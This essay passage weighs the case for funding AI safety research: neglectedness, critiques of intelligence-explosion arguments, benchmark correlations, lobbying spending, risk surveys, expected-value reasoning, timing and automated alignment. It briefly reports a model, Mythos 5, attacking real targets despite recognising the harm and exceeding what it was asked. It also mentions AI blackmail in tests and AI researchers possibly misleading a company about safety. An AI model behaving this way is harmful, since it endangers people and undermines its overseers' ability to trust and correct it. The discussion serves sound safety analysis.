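When he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on machine learning, he did not find those counterarguments. He gathered that most researchers were uninterested in the subject or afraid of seeming unserious, and had no concrete reasons to dismiss it. In June 2014 he wrote that he was trying to learn whether the inactivity reflected "justified confidence that action is not needed now".

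Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out soon afterwards. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it, but the prominent AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that there was a problem. The published criticisms did not persuade Karnofsky, and friends told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. He concluded that no field's researchers could be treated as the relevant experts. If so, researchers' silence was weak evidence about whether the question was worth studying, because people who have never considered a question neglect it whether or not it is valuable.

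Karnofsky's inquiry was informal. He relied on friends' impressions and judged the criticisms himself, and experts with a good objection may never have written it down. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he said he was not certain he had been right to change his mind.

The reply is also weaker now than it was in 2014. Most AI researchers have heard the argument about goals, and many have adopted some version of it. When they still avoid a topic such as agent foundations, their choice is better evidence about the topic's value than it was when they hadn't heard the argument. Conference and career pressures explain part of that choice, but donors should not assume they explain all of it.

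### Whether the risk is smaller than advocates think

A question can be clear and still matter less than its advocates believe. Much of the early case for studying AI goals came from the fear of an intelligence explosion. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but doubts that it would then quickly become far more intelligent than humans.

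The version Thorstad attacks requires machine intelligence to grow at an accelerating rate until machines are far beyond people, perhaps as far as people are beyond mice. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, compared with less than 18 months in a model that Thorstad takes from Bostrom. Rapid growth often slows. Thorstad gives the example of world population, which would have reached infinity in 2026 under a famous model from 1960.

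He gives several reasons to expect AI to slow down too. Good ideas get harder to find. For every billion dollars of research, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. A single slow step can hold up a whole process. If a tenth of a program's running time cannot be shortened, no improvement elsewhere will make it more than ten times as fast. Chips run into limits of energy, money and physics. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought linear gains in performance at best.

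Thorstad thinks claims this extraordinary need extraordinary evidence, and he finds the arguments for them thin. To support the idea that cleverer designers build proportionately cleverer machines, Chalmers compared Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. He also thinks the comparison conflates intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer.

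These are good objections to Chalmers, but the claim that ideas get harder to find does not refute the newer models of an explosion, because they already include it. In another of Thorstad's examples, research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, so companies needed 18 times as much research to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years. Research doubled about four times while transistor counts doubled about 21 times, which corresponds to an r of roughly five. In the feedback model, progress accelerates if r is above 1. There was no explosion because chips do not design their successors, but falling productivity alone would not have prevented one.

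The point about slow steps is harder to answer, because AI researchers need computing power for experiments, and nobody has established how far better thinking can replace it. Thorstad's paper is therefore a good reason to doubt the most extreme scenario. It is less relevant to a burst in which AI makes three years' progress in one. Such a burst would not make machines anywhere near a thousand times as intelligent as people, but it could still leave developers too little time to test them.

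Some of the danger does not depend on an intelligence explosion. Claude Mythos 5 attacked real targets in 2026 with the abilities it already had. That incident fell far short of human extinction, though, and Thorstad's other criticism still applies: an agent can seek some power without seeking enough to disempower humanity. He favours work on present problems, and names poverty, disease and the rise of authoritarianism in *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an episode of the podcast Into AI Safety.

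Other critics expect rapid progress in AI but slower effects on the world. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a separate species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will spread only as fast as people and organisations change. For example, AI may find new drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators and companies changed how they test drugs.

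Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan to measure progress towards it. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. They had leading AI agents write research papers, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. Those results are hard to reconcile with the report that AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development work under only high-level supervision, unless much of that work was easy to check. If it was, the figure overstates how close companies are to full automation.

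Their view leaves room for research on goals, since they count alignment as one defence among several, but it weakens the claim that everything depends on alignment. If hospitals, courts and banks adopt AI slowly, people will have more chances to notice a badly behaved system and withdraw it. This protection is weakest where a model can act over the internet without anyone adopting it, as Mythos 5 did.

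Ben Garfinkel, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a more general reason to suspect exaggeration. Suppose five risks each look 10% likely at first, and none of them is real. Researchers study four of them and rule them out. The fifth is hard to study, so its estimate stays at 10% and it becomes the most worrying. People who worry about existential risk tend to worry most about the risks that are hardest to analyse. Climate scientists can use tested models and historical records, while people who study the risk from AI rely on analogies, abstract arguments and the behaviour of today's systems.

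Garfinkel thinks that clearer understanding would probably make people less worried about AI. He still considers it rational to focus on AI, because there is a small chance that clearer understanding would make them much more worried. That is a better reply than insisting that the risk is high. A donor who accepts it should want studies that could lower the estimate of risk as well as raise it, which a study designed only to produce frightening examples cannot do.

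### Whether the research would reduce the risk

A donor can accept the risk and still doubt that the proposed research would help. Karnofsky (2012) made that case in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, a post on LessWrong. The institute wanted to work out, before anyone built a very powerful AI, how to give such a system a goal that it could safely pursue without limit.

Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute switched its system on, even if it had a formal argument that the design was safe and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked that argument. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

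Karnofsky preferred AI systems that work as tools. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to follow it. An agent would calculate the best action and carry it out. He saw no reason why a very capable AI could not work like Google Maps, and he thought the institute was encouraging people to build the more dangerous kind.

He also expected the theory to become irrelevant, and compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. He thought it more than 90% likely that the institute's distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant. The research would then most likely have no effect, and any effect it did have would increase the risk.

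Karnofsky also had doubts about the organisation. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. He wrote that donors should not fund a group just because it was the only one working on a cause, and suggested that those who cared about human extinction set money aside for later grants to other groups.

By 2016 he had changed his mind about the cause. He had not seen any AI researcher use his argument about tools, so he thought it was less likely to explain why experts had stayed away. He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, and now thought that agents might be easier to build than tools and that it might be very hard to see how modern systems reach their answers. He also thought MIRI was better run.

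Events have gone against Karnofsky's 2012 view of tools. Companies now sell models that write and run code, send messages and operate computers. But his doubts about theory look more justified. Developers made these agents by training a model, testing it and training it again, which is much closer to the experiments he wanted than to writing down a goal and proving it safe. Anthropic's comparison of ways to stop blackmail needed models that did not exist in 2012, so a donor who had saved the money could have paid for research that was impossible when the field was most neglected.

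Safety research can also do harm by helping companies build more capable systems sooner, or it can measure capability under another name. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) set out to detect the second problem. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and used a method for finding a common factor to reduce them to one capability score per model. This score accounted for 71% of the variance in the test scores. They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each of several safety benchmarks, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. A negative correlation means that more capable models tended to do worse on the safety benchmark.

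| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | graduate-level science questions | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
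| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

The top four benchmarks in the table correlate with capability at least as strongly as the capability tests correlate with one another (0.68 on average). Companies will raise these scores anyway as they build better models, so a donor who pays to raise them may add very little. The bottom two measure behaviour that got worse as models became more capable, so improving it takes deliberate work.

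The study does not show that research behind the top four is useless, because a correlation across many models does not reveal what a new method could do for one of them. Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, which grades a model's stated confidence in its answers. It has a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy across models, but researchers can still use it to compare ways of improving a single model's confidence estimates. GPQA is also an odd target, because its creators wanted questions hard enough for experiments on how people can supervise an AI that knows more than they do. Better models naturally answer more of these questions, and this is little evidence about the supervision methods.

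Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge may rise with capability while scores on tests of behaviour may not, though they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring it. Later evidence supports the distinction. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, if asked, it could say that an attack would harm real people. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models opposed coercive power more strongly, but only in choices between descriptions, so the finding may not mean that larger models behave better.

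A donor can therefore answer this objection by funding work on behaviour that stays the same or gets worse as models improve, because that work is less likely to happen without dedicated funding. A small group can also add more in a neglected area. An institute with 20 researchers adds almost nothing to capabilities research, on which companies spend many billions of dollars, but it could double the amount of work on a neglected kind of misbehaviour.

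### Whether something else is more neglected

Anyone who argues that a cause deserves priority because it is neglected has to accept the same argument for other causes. In 2026 some donors used it to favour political advocacy over research. Michael Dickens, who reviewed the field for the research group Rethink Priorities, argues that safety research reduces risk only if governments and companies act on it. In the summary of his review, he estimates that work to get safety ideas adopted receives less than a tenth as much money as research. He also cites a count, based on LinkedIn profiles, of three AI governance researchers for every advocate.

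Spending on lobbying looks even more lopsided. Eleven big technology companies spent more than $105 million lobbying the US federal government in 2025. The Center for AI Safety's political arm, a leading advocate for safety laws, spent $310,000. Meanwhile, research and training groups were receiving grants in the tens of millions of dollars, including about $37 million for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned.

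A ratio of more than 300 to one exaggerates the imbalance because it compares eleven companies, which lobby about taxes, privacy and competition as well as AI, with a single non-profit. OpenAI alone spent $2.99 million, about ten times as much as the Center for AI Safety's political arm. The ratio also leaves out the $20 million that Anthropic gave to Public First Action, which lobbies for safety laws. But Public First Action could not spend that money on the 2026 midterm elections, while Leading the Future, a political fund that OpenAI president Greg Brockman helped to finance, had $125 million.

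Lobbying also differs from research because opponents push back. Suppose, very crudely, that each side's influence equals its share of total spending. If companies spend $105 million and advocates spend $310,000, another $1 million raises the advocates' share by 0.9 percentage points. If advocates already spent $10 million, the same $1 million would raise it by 0.8 points. If returns were logarithmic, the next dollar would be worth about 32 times as much to advocates spending $310,000 as to advocates spending $10 million. Here it is worth only slightly more, because its value depends mainly on how much the opponents spend.

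American tax law puts lobbying at a further, smaller disadvantage. A donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a research charity pays about $659,000 after federal tax relief. Gifts to groups that can lobby without limit get no such relief, so at the same cost the donor can give them only $659,000. A dollar of advocacy must therefore do about 1.5 times as much good as a dollar of research to be the better choice, which it easily could if Dickens is right.

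A more serious worry is that advocacy can do harm. Dickens believes that much past advocacy about AI risk backfired because it stressed how important AI would be, which encouraged some people to build it. He thinks advocates can avoid this by talking about AI's danger instead, and he cites his own research suggesting that peaceful protests increase public support. But he says he has no direct evidence on milder forms of advocacy, and that some people he respects expect advocacy to backfire by default. We can't tell whether a campaign will do harm from how neglected its cause is. If it does, it may do the most harm per dollar when hardly anyone else is campaigning.

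To show that safety laws are politically possible, Dickens cites SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the state legislature passed in 2024 but the governor vetoed. One near miss is encouraging but weak evidence. Dickens also acknowledges that he spent only three months on the review and has no background in policy. His case for more advocacy is still reasonable, and stronger than it looks from the raw lobbying figures.

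Research and advocacy also depend on each other. Suppose a safety method would remove 20% of the risk if every company used it, but only a tenth of the industry adopts it, so it removes 2%. Doubling adoption or doubling the method's effectiveness would each raise this to 4%, so a donor should pay for whichever is cheaper. A law requiring companies to test for dangerous goals achieves little if nobody knows how to run the test, which is still partly true. Advocacy for simpler rules, such as requiring companies to report incidents, does not depend on more research.

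The case for societal resilience is similar. Kapoor and colleagues call this ability to withstand and recover from AI failures and misuse "the most neglected component" of defence. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* argues that even a perfectly aligned system could do serious harm in democracies, economies and legal systems that are not ready for it. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that US critical infrastructure is coming to depend on AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks.

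These arguments deserve weight because resilience can work even if alignment fails. A hospital that can run on paper for a week is safer whether its software fails because of a hidden goal, a hacker or a faulty update. Resilience also doesn't require settling whether intelligence is a single thing. But it would probably be much less useful against a system that could outplan every human defence.

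The claim that resilience is the most neglected part of defence is less well supported than the claim that it is useful. Kapoor and colleagues give no figures to show that it is neglected when announcing their new organisation, which will work on resilience. Noema compares spending on institutions with spending on AI capabilities, a ratio that would make safety research look just as neglected. Governments and companies already pay for cybersecurity, emergency planning and public health, much of which would help in an AI disaster. The OpenAI Foundation's programme for AI resilience may give $250 million in 2026. Whether resilience is neglected depends on how much of this spending is counted.

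The boundary between resilience work and research on AI is also unclear. Bau Lab studies the internal workings of models, and its *Creating Resilience in AI* lists the science of understanding AI as one of three investments needed for resilience. By that definition, a study of how training produces goals counts as resilience work. Donors can avoid this problem by comparing specific projects.

### What a donor has to show besides neglect

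A good case for a grant explains why other people have left the work undone. The benefits may go mostly to the public, or the work may take longer than a student has to finish a thesis. In either case, the work could still be valuable. If several able people tried the problem and gave up, the donor needs to know what has changed since. Asking a few qualified researchers why they are not doing the work takes very little effort.

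The donor also needs to know who would use the result. If researchers measured how the effects of alignment training change with a model's size, a company's alignment team could use the answer to decide how far to trust its methods on the next model. It is harder to say who would use a new theorem about ideal agents. Such a theorem may still be useful years later, but a donor who funds it is relying mainly on the theorist's judgement.

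The value of a grant also depends on what would happen without it. A company that expects to profit from the answer to a research question will probably pay for the work, and a safety score that rises with capability will probably rise anyway. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 50% chance that a project will produce a sound answer, a 40% chance that somebody will act on it, and a 50% chance that nobody else would have paid for it in time. If each estimate assumes that the earlier conditions are met, the grant has a 10% chance of making a difference. To justify the grant, that difference would have to do at least ten times as much good as the same money would be certain to do elsewhere. Knowing that only eight people work on agent foundations may help the donor estimate the last of these probabilities, but it does not establish any of them.

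## Deciding to fund when the risk and its date are uncertain

Nobody knows how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe, or when it might happen. People often have to spend money guarding against uncertain dangers like this. A town council may build a flood barrier without knowing whether the river will ever reach it, as long as it can roughly estimate the probability of a flood, how much the barrier would help, and how long it would take to build. Donors to AI safety need the same kinds of estimates, but theirs are much rougher.

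### What experts estimate

The figure people quote most often comes from a 2023 survey in which AI researchers estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered this question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because some people gave very high probabilities.

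Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that this way of framing the question encourages alarm. Wording does affect the answers. According to Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex, researchers in the 2016 round of the survey gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2062. When asked about every occupation instead of every task, they gave 2139.

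O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, avoided probabilities because they think these hide how uncertain and divided researchers are. In mid-2024 they surveyed 4,260 AI researchers and asked what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control, while 11% named malicious use. This is good evidence about researchers' priorities, although fewer than one in twelve of the people invited took part. It is compatible with the 5% figure, because someone who sees a 5% chance of disaster may still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening.

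More recent forecasts depend on how fast AI improves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of experts surveyed in May and June 2026 estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Their median estimate was 2% if AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant, and 10% if by then it matches or beats the best people at mental and physical work.

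The institute's earlier project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The sceptics were mostly superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites higher estimates from two groups of forecasters, Samotsvety Forecasting and the AI Futures Project.

| Who | Event | Estimate |
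|---|---|---|
| Sceptics in the 22-person project | existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Expert panel, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| Expert panel, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |
| Concerned experts in the 22-person project | existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
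| Samotsvety Forecasting | takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 | 25% |
| AI Futures Project | catastrophe if companies develop AI at full speed | 75% |

These figures are for different events, so averaging them would be a mistake. Even in the 22-person project, where everyone forecast the same event, the concerned group's estimate was about 170 times the sceptics'.

The forecasters' record gives some reason to put less weight on the lowest estimates. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, in an earlier tournament, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. But forecasters can underestimate AI's capabilities and still be right that it won't kill hundreds of millions of people.

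Some people close to the technology have become more worried. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Company researchers may know about unreleased models, but the most worried among them are the most likely to speak out, so their statements are weak evidence of what a typical colleague thinks.

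### From a probability to a grant

Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose donors spend $1 billion on research that removes a hundredth of the risk, and that a catastrophe would kill 800 million people, roughly a tenth of the world's population. If the chance of catastrophe is 2%, the research lowers it to 1.98%. That prevents 160,000 deaths in expectation, at $6,250 each.

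| Chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths prevented | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 9,600 | about $104,000 |
| 2% | 160,000 | $6,250 |
| 10% | 800,000 | $1,250 |

The cheapest health programmes save a life for about $3,000. AI research is a better choice than these programmes at 10% but not at 2%. A government might reasonably choose differently, because American regulators commonly treat preventing one death as worth around $10 million. By that standard, even the sceptics' 0.12% easily justifies the spending. Society could therefore be spending too little on AI safety even if a particular donor would do more good by fighting malaria.

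The least certain part of the example is the assumption that $1 billion of research removes a hundredth of the risk. That figure is invented, and nobody has measured the real one. If the true figure is a thousandth, every cost in the table rises tenfold, and health programmes are also the better choice at a 10% probability of catastrophe. Donors who argue only about that probability neglect the effect of research, which matters just as much to the result.

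A common objection is that this kind of reasoning can justify anything. Philosophers illustrate it with a stranger who asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers to save a trillion trillion lives. Even if you put the chance that he is honest at one in a billion billion, giving him the wallet saves a million lives in expectation. If you doubt him more, he can promise more lives. Some arguments for reducing existential risk have a similar form, because they count all the people who might ever live if humanity survives, which makes almost any probability above zero enough to justify acting.

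The case for AI safety research does not depend on stakes or probabilities like these. The example counts nobody born after the catastrophe, and most of the estimates above are between 2% and 25%. People buy insurance and wear seat belts to protect against smaller risks.

This reply is good, but it covers only the probability of the danger. The probability that a particular grant prevents the catastrophe is far smaller. At a risk of 2%, the whole $1 billion has a one in 5,000 chance of preventing it. If each dollar contributes equally, a $1 million grant has a one in 5 million chance.

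A small contribution to a large effort can be reasonable, just as people have reason to vote even though a single vote rarely decides an election. But past elections show how often one vote matters, while donors have no such record for AI safety. A donor who guesses that their gift has a one in 5 million chance of making a difference could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred and never find out. It therefore makes sense to prefer projects whose results people can check along the way, and to distrust any case for funding that works only if a guess at a tiny probability is exactly right.

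### Studies that change a later decision

Research can also be worth funding because its results help donors decide what to do next. Suppose a donor is considering a $100 million programme to make alignment training work on much larger models. The programme is worth $400 million if today's methods would fail on those models, and nothing if they would keep working. The donor thinks the two cases are equally likely, so the programme is worth $200 million on average, and the expected net gain from funding it is $100 million.

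Suppose a $5 million study could reveal in advance which case is true. Half the time, it would show that the methods fail, and the donor would fund the programme for a net gain of $300 million. Otherwise, it would show that they keep working, and the donor would not spend the $100 million. The average gain is $150 million, or $145 million after paying for the study.

The study therefore increases the expected gain by $45 million, all of it from cases where the study finds little danger. If it finds that the methods fail, the donor has spent $5 million on the study and does what they would have done without it.

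Real studies can be wrong. If this one gave the right answer 80% of the time in either case, it would add only $10 million before its own cost. If it were right 75% of the time or less, it would add nothing, because the programme would be worth at least its cost even after a reassuring result. Before funding a study, a donor can ask which results would change the plan. If none would, and the study has no other use, the donor should turn it down.

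Research on how the effects of alignment training change with model size passes this test. Funders could move money to other problems if training on reasons worked better in larger models, and companies would have grounds to delay a release if it worked worse. Research on how fast AI will improve also seems to pass, because the expert panel thought the risk by 2100 was five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. But research is useful here only if someone acts on the result, so the study in the example is worth nothing if the donor has already promised the $100 million.

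### Whether it is too early

Many people accept that advanced AI could be dangerous but have thought it too early to work on reducing the danger. In 2015 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was still making a similar argument in 2024, saying that researchers needed at least a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat before they tried to control systems much smarter than people.

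In the 2016 survey that Slate Star Codex describes, 70% of the AI researchers surveyed accepted that an argument about badly chosen AI goals pointed to a real problem of at least moderate importance. But 63% thought that working on it then was less valuable than working on other problems in the field. The researchers also guessed that it would be about 80 years before machines could do AI research as well as people. Ten years later, AI was already doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with little supervision.

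The economist Robin Hanson made a more careful case for waiting in an online debate in the late 2010s. He argued that donors could save their money, let it grow, and spend it once people knew what the relevant systems looked like. He thought that solving a problem depends mostly on the total resources people devote to it, and much less on how long they work on it. An intelligence explosion would be an exception because it might give no warning, but he considered one unlikely. In the meantime, he wanted a few people to watch for signs of trouble and warn everyone else if they saw any.

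One reply was that the field lacked skilled people more than money. Money in a bank can grow, but researchers who put off working on alignment do not create more researchers by waiting. Others doubted that a late surge of people could make up for lost time. One commenter guessed that a software project's output is proportional to time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. If research followed that rule, finishing in half the time would require squaring the number of people. A team of 10 would have to grow to 100, and the 1,100 people in McAleese's estimate to 1.2 million. The rule is too pessimistic for problems that teams can work on independently, since each team adds its own chance of a breakthrough.

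The value of an early start depends on when powerful AI arrives. Suppose the necessary research takes ten years, and powerful AI arrives in 5, 12 or 30 years.

| Powerful AI arrives in | Probability | Research starts now | Research starts in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 30% | too late | too late |
| 12 years | 40% | in time | too late |
| 30 years | 30% | in time | in time |
| Total chance of finishing in time | | 70% | 30% |

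Waiting five years lowers the chance of finishing in time by 40 percentage points. The whole drop comes from the case where AI arrives in 12 years, because the ten-year project would then finish three years too late. If AI arrives in five years, the project is useless whenever it starts, so a donor worried about that case should pay for something quicker.

Hanson could answer that later research would go faster because people would have real systems to study. If research that starts in five years takes less than seven years, it also finishes before year 12, and the delay does no harm. Early research may also prove irrelevant, as Turing's advice about punch cards would have been. If it is only half as likely to be useful as later research, the 70% falls to 35%, which is only slightly better than waiting.

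Real forecasts are spread over many more dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert on its panel gives an 80% chance of artificial general intelligence before 2100. The institute defines this as an affordable system that outperforms highly skilled professionals at almost all non-physical work. If it arrives, the experts give a 25% chance that it comes by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050.

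A ten-year project would end in 2036 if it started now and in 2041 if it started in five years. Interpolating between the panel's dates gives a roughly 8% chance that such a system arrives between those years, so waiting would lower the chance of finishing before it arrives by about eight percentage points instead of 40. The argument for an early start is much weaker with the panel's dates than with the example's, and it also weakens if AI is extremely far off. In a 2020 talk, *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris accepted that nobody should work on the subject if AI were 500 years away and another technology were about to transform the world first.

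The panel's dates may be too late, however. In spring 2026, its median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. In early May, METR estimated that a preview of Mythos had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,171 AI company staff, including Kaplan and Pachocki, says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. A system could also become dangerous long before it meets the panel's demanding definition.

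Now that capable systems exist, the early theoretical work has a mixed record, but some of its warnings were right. The attacks by Mythos 5 fit both early theses about AI goals, because the model went ahead despite being able to recognise harm, and it used means nobody had asked for. Alexander was therefore right that people could identify the broad problem early.

Theory contributed much less to solutions. Anthropic's researchers learned how to reduce blackmail by experimenting on models, without the formal account of a safe goal that MIRI had sought. Hanson had said that useful work would come once people could see the actual systems, and so far he looks largely right.

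His advice to keep only a few people watching looks worse. McAleese estimates that about 400 people were already working on AI safety when ChatGPT came out in late 2022. If there had been only a handful, universities and companies would have had to train nearly everyone from scratch while new models were arriving every few months. Early funding may have done more good by preparing those people than by producing most of their papers.

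### Waiting for AI to do the research

AI may soon do most of the research itself, which gives some people a new reason to wait. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites an assessment in which Claude Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time. If systems like this can also study alignment, a donor might do better to save money and fund their research later.

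Suppose AI becomes able to do research ten times as fast as people in three years. If a team waits until then to start a project that would take people ten years, it will need one year and finish at the end of year four. A team that starts now will have seven years of work left when the AI arrives, which will take about eight months. Its three years of labour will have brought the result forward by less than four months. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* suggests that people who leave most safety work for this late period probably just lack ideas, but acknowledges that their reasoning has some logic.

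AI can already do some of this work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 that change a model's training to fix one fault at a time, such as deception or flattery. The agents reliably improved scores on several safety benchmarks and largely preserved the model's other abilities. Their best methods outperformed ideas from 28 human researchers, who had an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety.

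The comparison favours the agents, because each person had at most eight hours and one attempt, while the agents could try a method, see its score and revise it. The tasks also had tests that showed whether a fix had worked. As with Anthropic's blackmail tests, a better score may not mean better behaviour elsewhere. There is no agreed test for what goals a far more capable system would have, so automated researchers will probably be least reliable on that subject.

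*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains why mistakes in safety research done by AIs would be hard to catch. In most fields, people can try a design, watch it fail and correct it. Nobody can safely do that with an AI that might cause a disaster, so researchers have to study substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how well the results apply to the real danger. Reviewers may also find an AI's errors harder to spot than a person's. A team of AIs could therefore convince a company that a dangerous system is safe, even if none of them is trying to deceive anyone.

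AI saves less time if people have to judge the results. Suppose a fifth of the ten-year project is judgement that AI cannot speed up. A team that waits three years before starting then needs another 2.8 years, and finishes late in year six. If people can do all of this judgement in advance, by deciding what evidence of safety they would accept and building tests for it, the team finishes about two years sooner. That gives donors a reason to pay now for the parts of research that AI will be slowest to take over.

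*We should try to automate AI safety work asap* makes a related distinction between automating a process that people have designed and automating research itself, including the choice of ideas. It argues that AI can already take over many such processes but probably can't take over research as a whole, and it recommends preparing for systems that can.

AI may also speed up capabilities research first, which would leave safety researchers with less time. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times as fast before safety research does, because capabilities research has clearer measures of success and depends more on engineering. The forecast rests on about a week's thought and a very uncertain model, but the reasons behind it are plausible. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*,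 argues that researchers lack clear frameworks for thinking about what would happen if AI systems kept designing better ones. A donor who waits for that process to produce safety research is relying on something nobody yet knows how to predict.

The essay *there should be usd100m grants to automate ai safety* proposes spending far more, $1 billion to $50 billion a year across the field for the next two or three years, including large grants to automate safety research with AI labour. Donors have already reached the bottom of that range, and Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution, which plans to automate alignment research, is larger than the $100 million grants in the essay's title.

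Donors can pay for computing power almost at once, but organisations take longer to build because they have to hire people, train them and learn whose judgement to trust. An institute with 20 staff that can grow by half each year without getting worse at its work needs four years to reach 100. If AI will be doing most of the research by then, the institute has to start hiring now to have 100 people ready to direct that research and check the results.

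## What dedicated funding has produced, and its weaknesses

For more than a decade, donors, companies and governments have paid people to work on AI safety, so funding specialists now has a track record. Five programmes show the main ways of spending the money: small grants to academics, a training course, a team inside a company, a government-led fund, and Coefficient Giving's very large grant to Resolution.

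| Programme | Money | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute grants, 2015 | about $7 million | 37 of about 300 applicants |
| MATS training programme, since 2019 | $250,000 in its first grant | 5 fellows at first, now about 100 in each cohort |
| OpenAI's Superalignment team, 2023 to 2024 | a promised fifth of the company's computing power | OpenAI staff |
| Alignment Project, since 2025 | £27 million | 60 of more than 800 applicants |
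| Resolution, 2026 | $160 million | one institute, which plans to have 40 to 80 staff |

### The grants of 2015

The Future of Life Institute ran the first formal competition for AI safety grants, mostly with Elon Musk's money. Expert reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter of applicants to write full proposals, according to Tegmark's *AI grant results* (2015). A panel then chose 37 winners, who received an average of about $190,000. Kumar's *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (2015) lists projects on learning people's preferences from their behaviour, the economic effects of AI and human control of weapons. One grant addressed AI goals directly, funding Benja Fallenstein of MIRI to study how to keep superintelligent systems aligned with human values.

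Musk's money covered only $6 million of grants in this round. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 so that the panel could fund all the proposals it thought strongest. Without that money, the extra projects would very probably have won nothing from the competition, though Open Philanthropy thought some of the winners would have found funding elsewhere. The addition also avoided a restriction on Musk's gift, which had to be paid out in three yearly instalments of $2 million. A one-year project would draw only on the first instalment, so the institute could not fund short projects and still spend the whole gift.

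Open Philanthropy hoped for long-term benefits, so it did not expect to be able to say confidently how well the projects were succeeding. Eleven years later, the most visible results are the careers of researchers it helped fund. Paul Christiano and Owain Evans led winning projects on how AI systems could learn what people value. Christiano was later lead author of the 2017 paper behind today's training from human feedback, and Evans was senior author of Betley's paper on emergent misalignment. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, reported a grant of $49,310, enough for one part-time researcher for a year. During that year, AI Impacts ran its first large survey of AI researchers. A later round produced the widely quoted 5% estimate of the risk of extinction or something similar.

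These three successes make the 37 projects look better than they were as a group. Christiano, Evans and Grace were all working on these questions before the grants and would probably have continued without them. The grants made their work easier and showed other academics that somebody would pay for such research.

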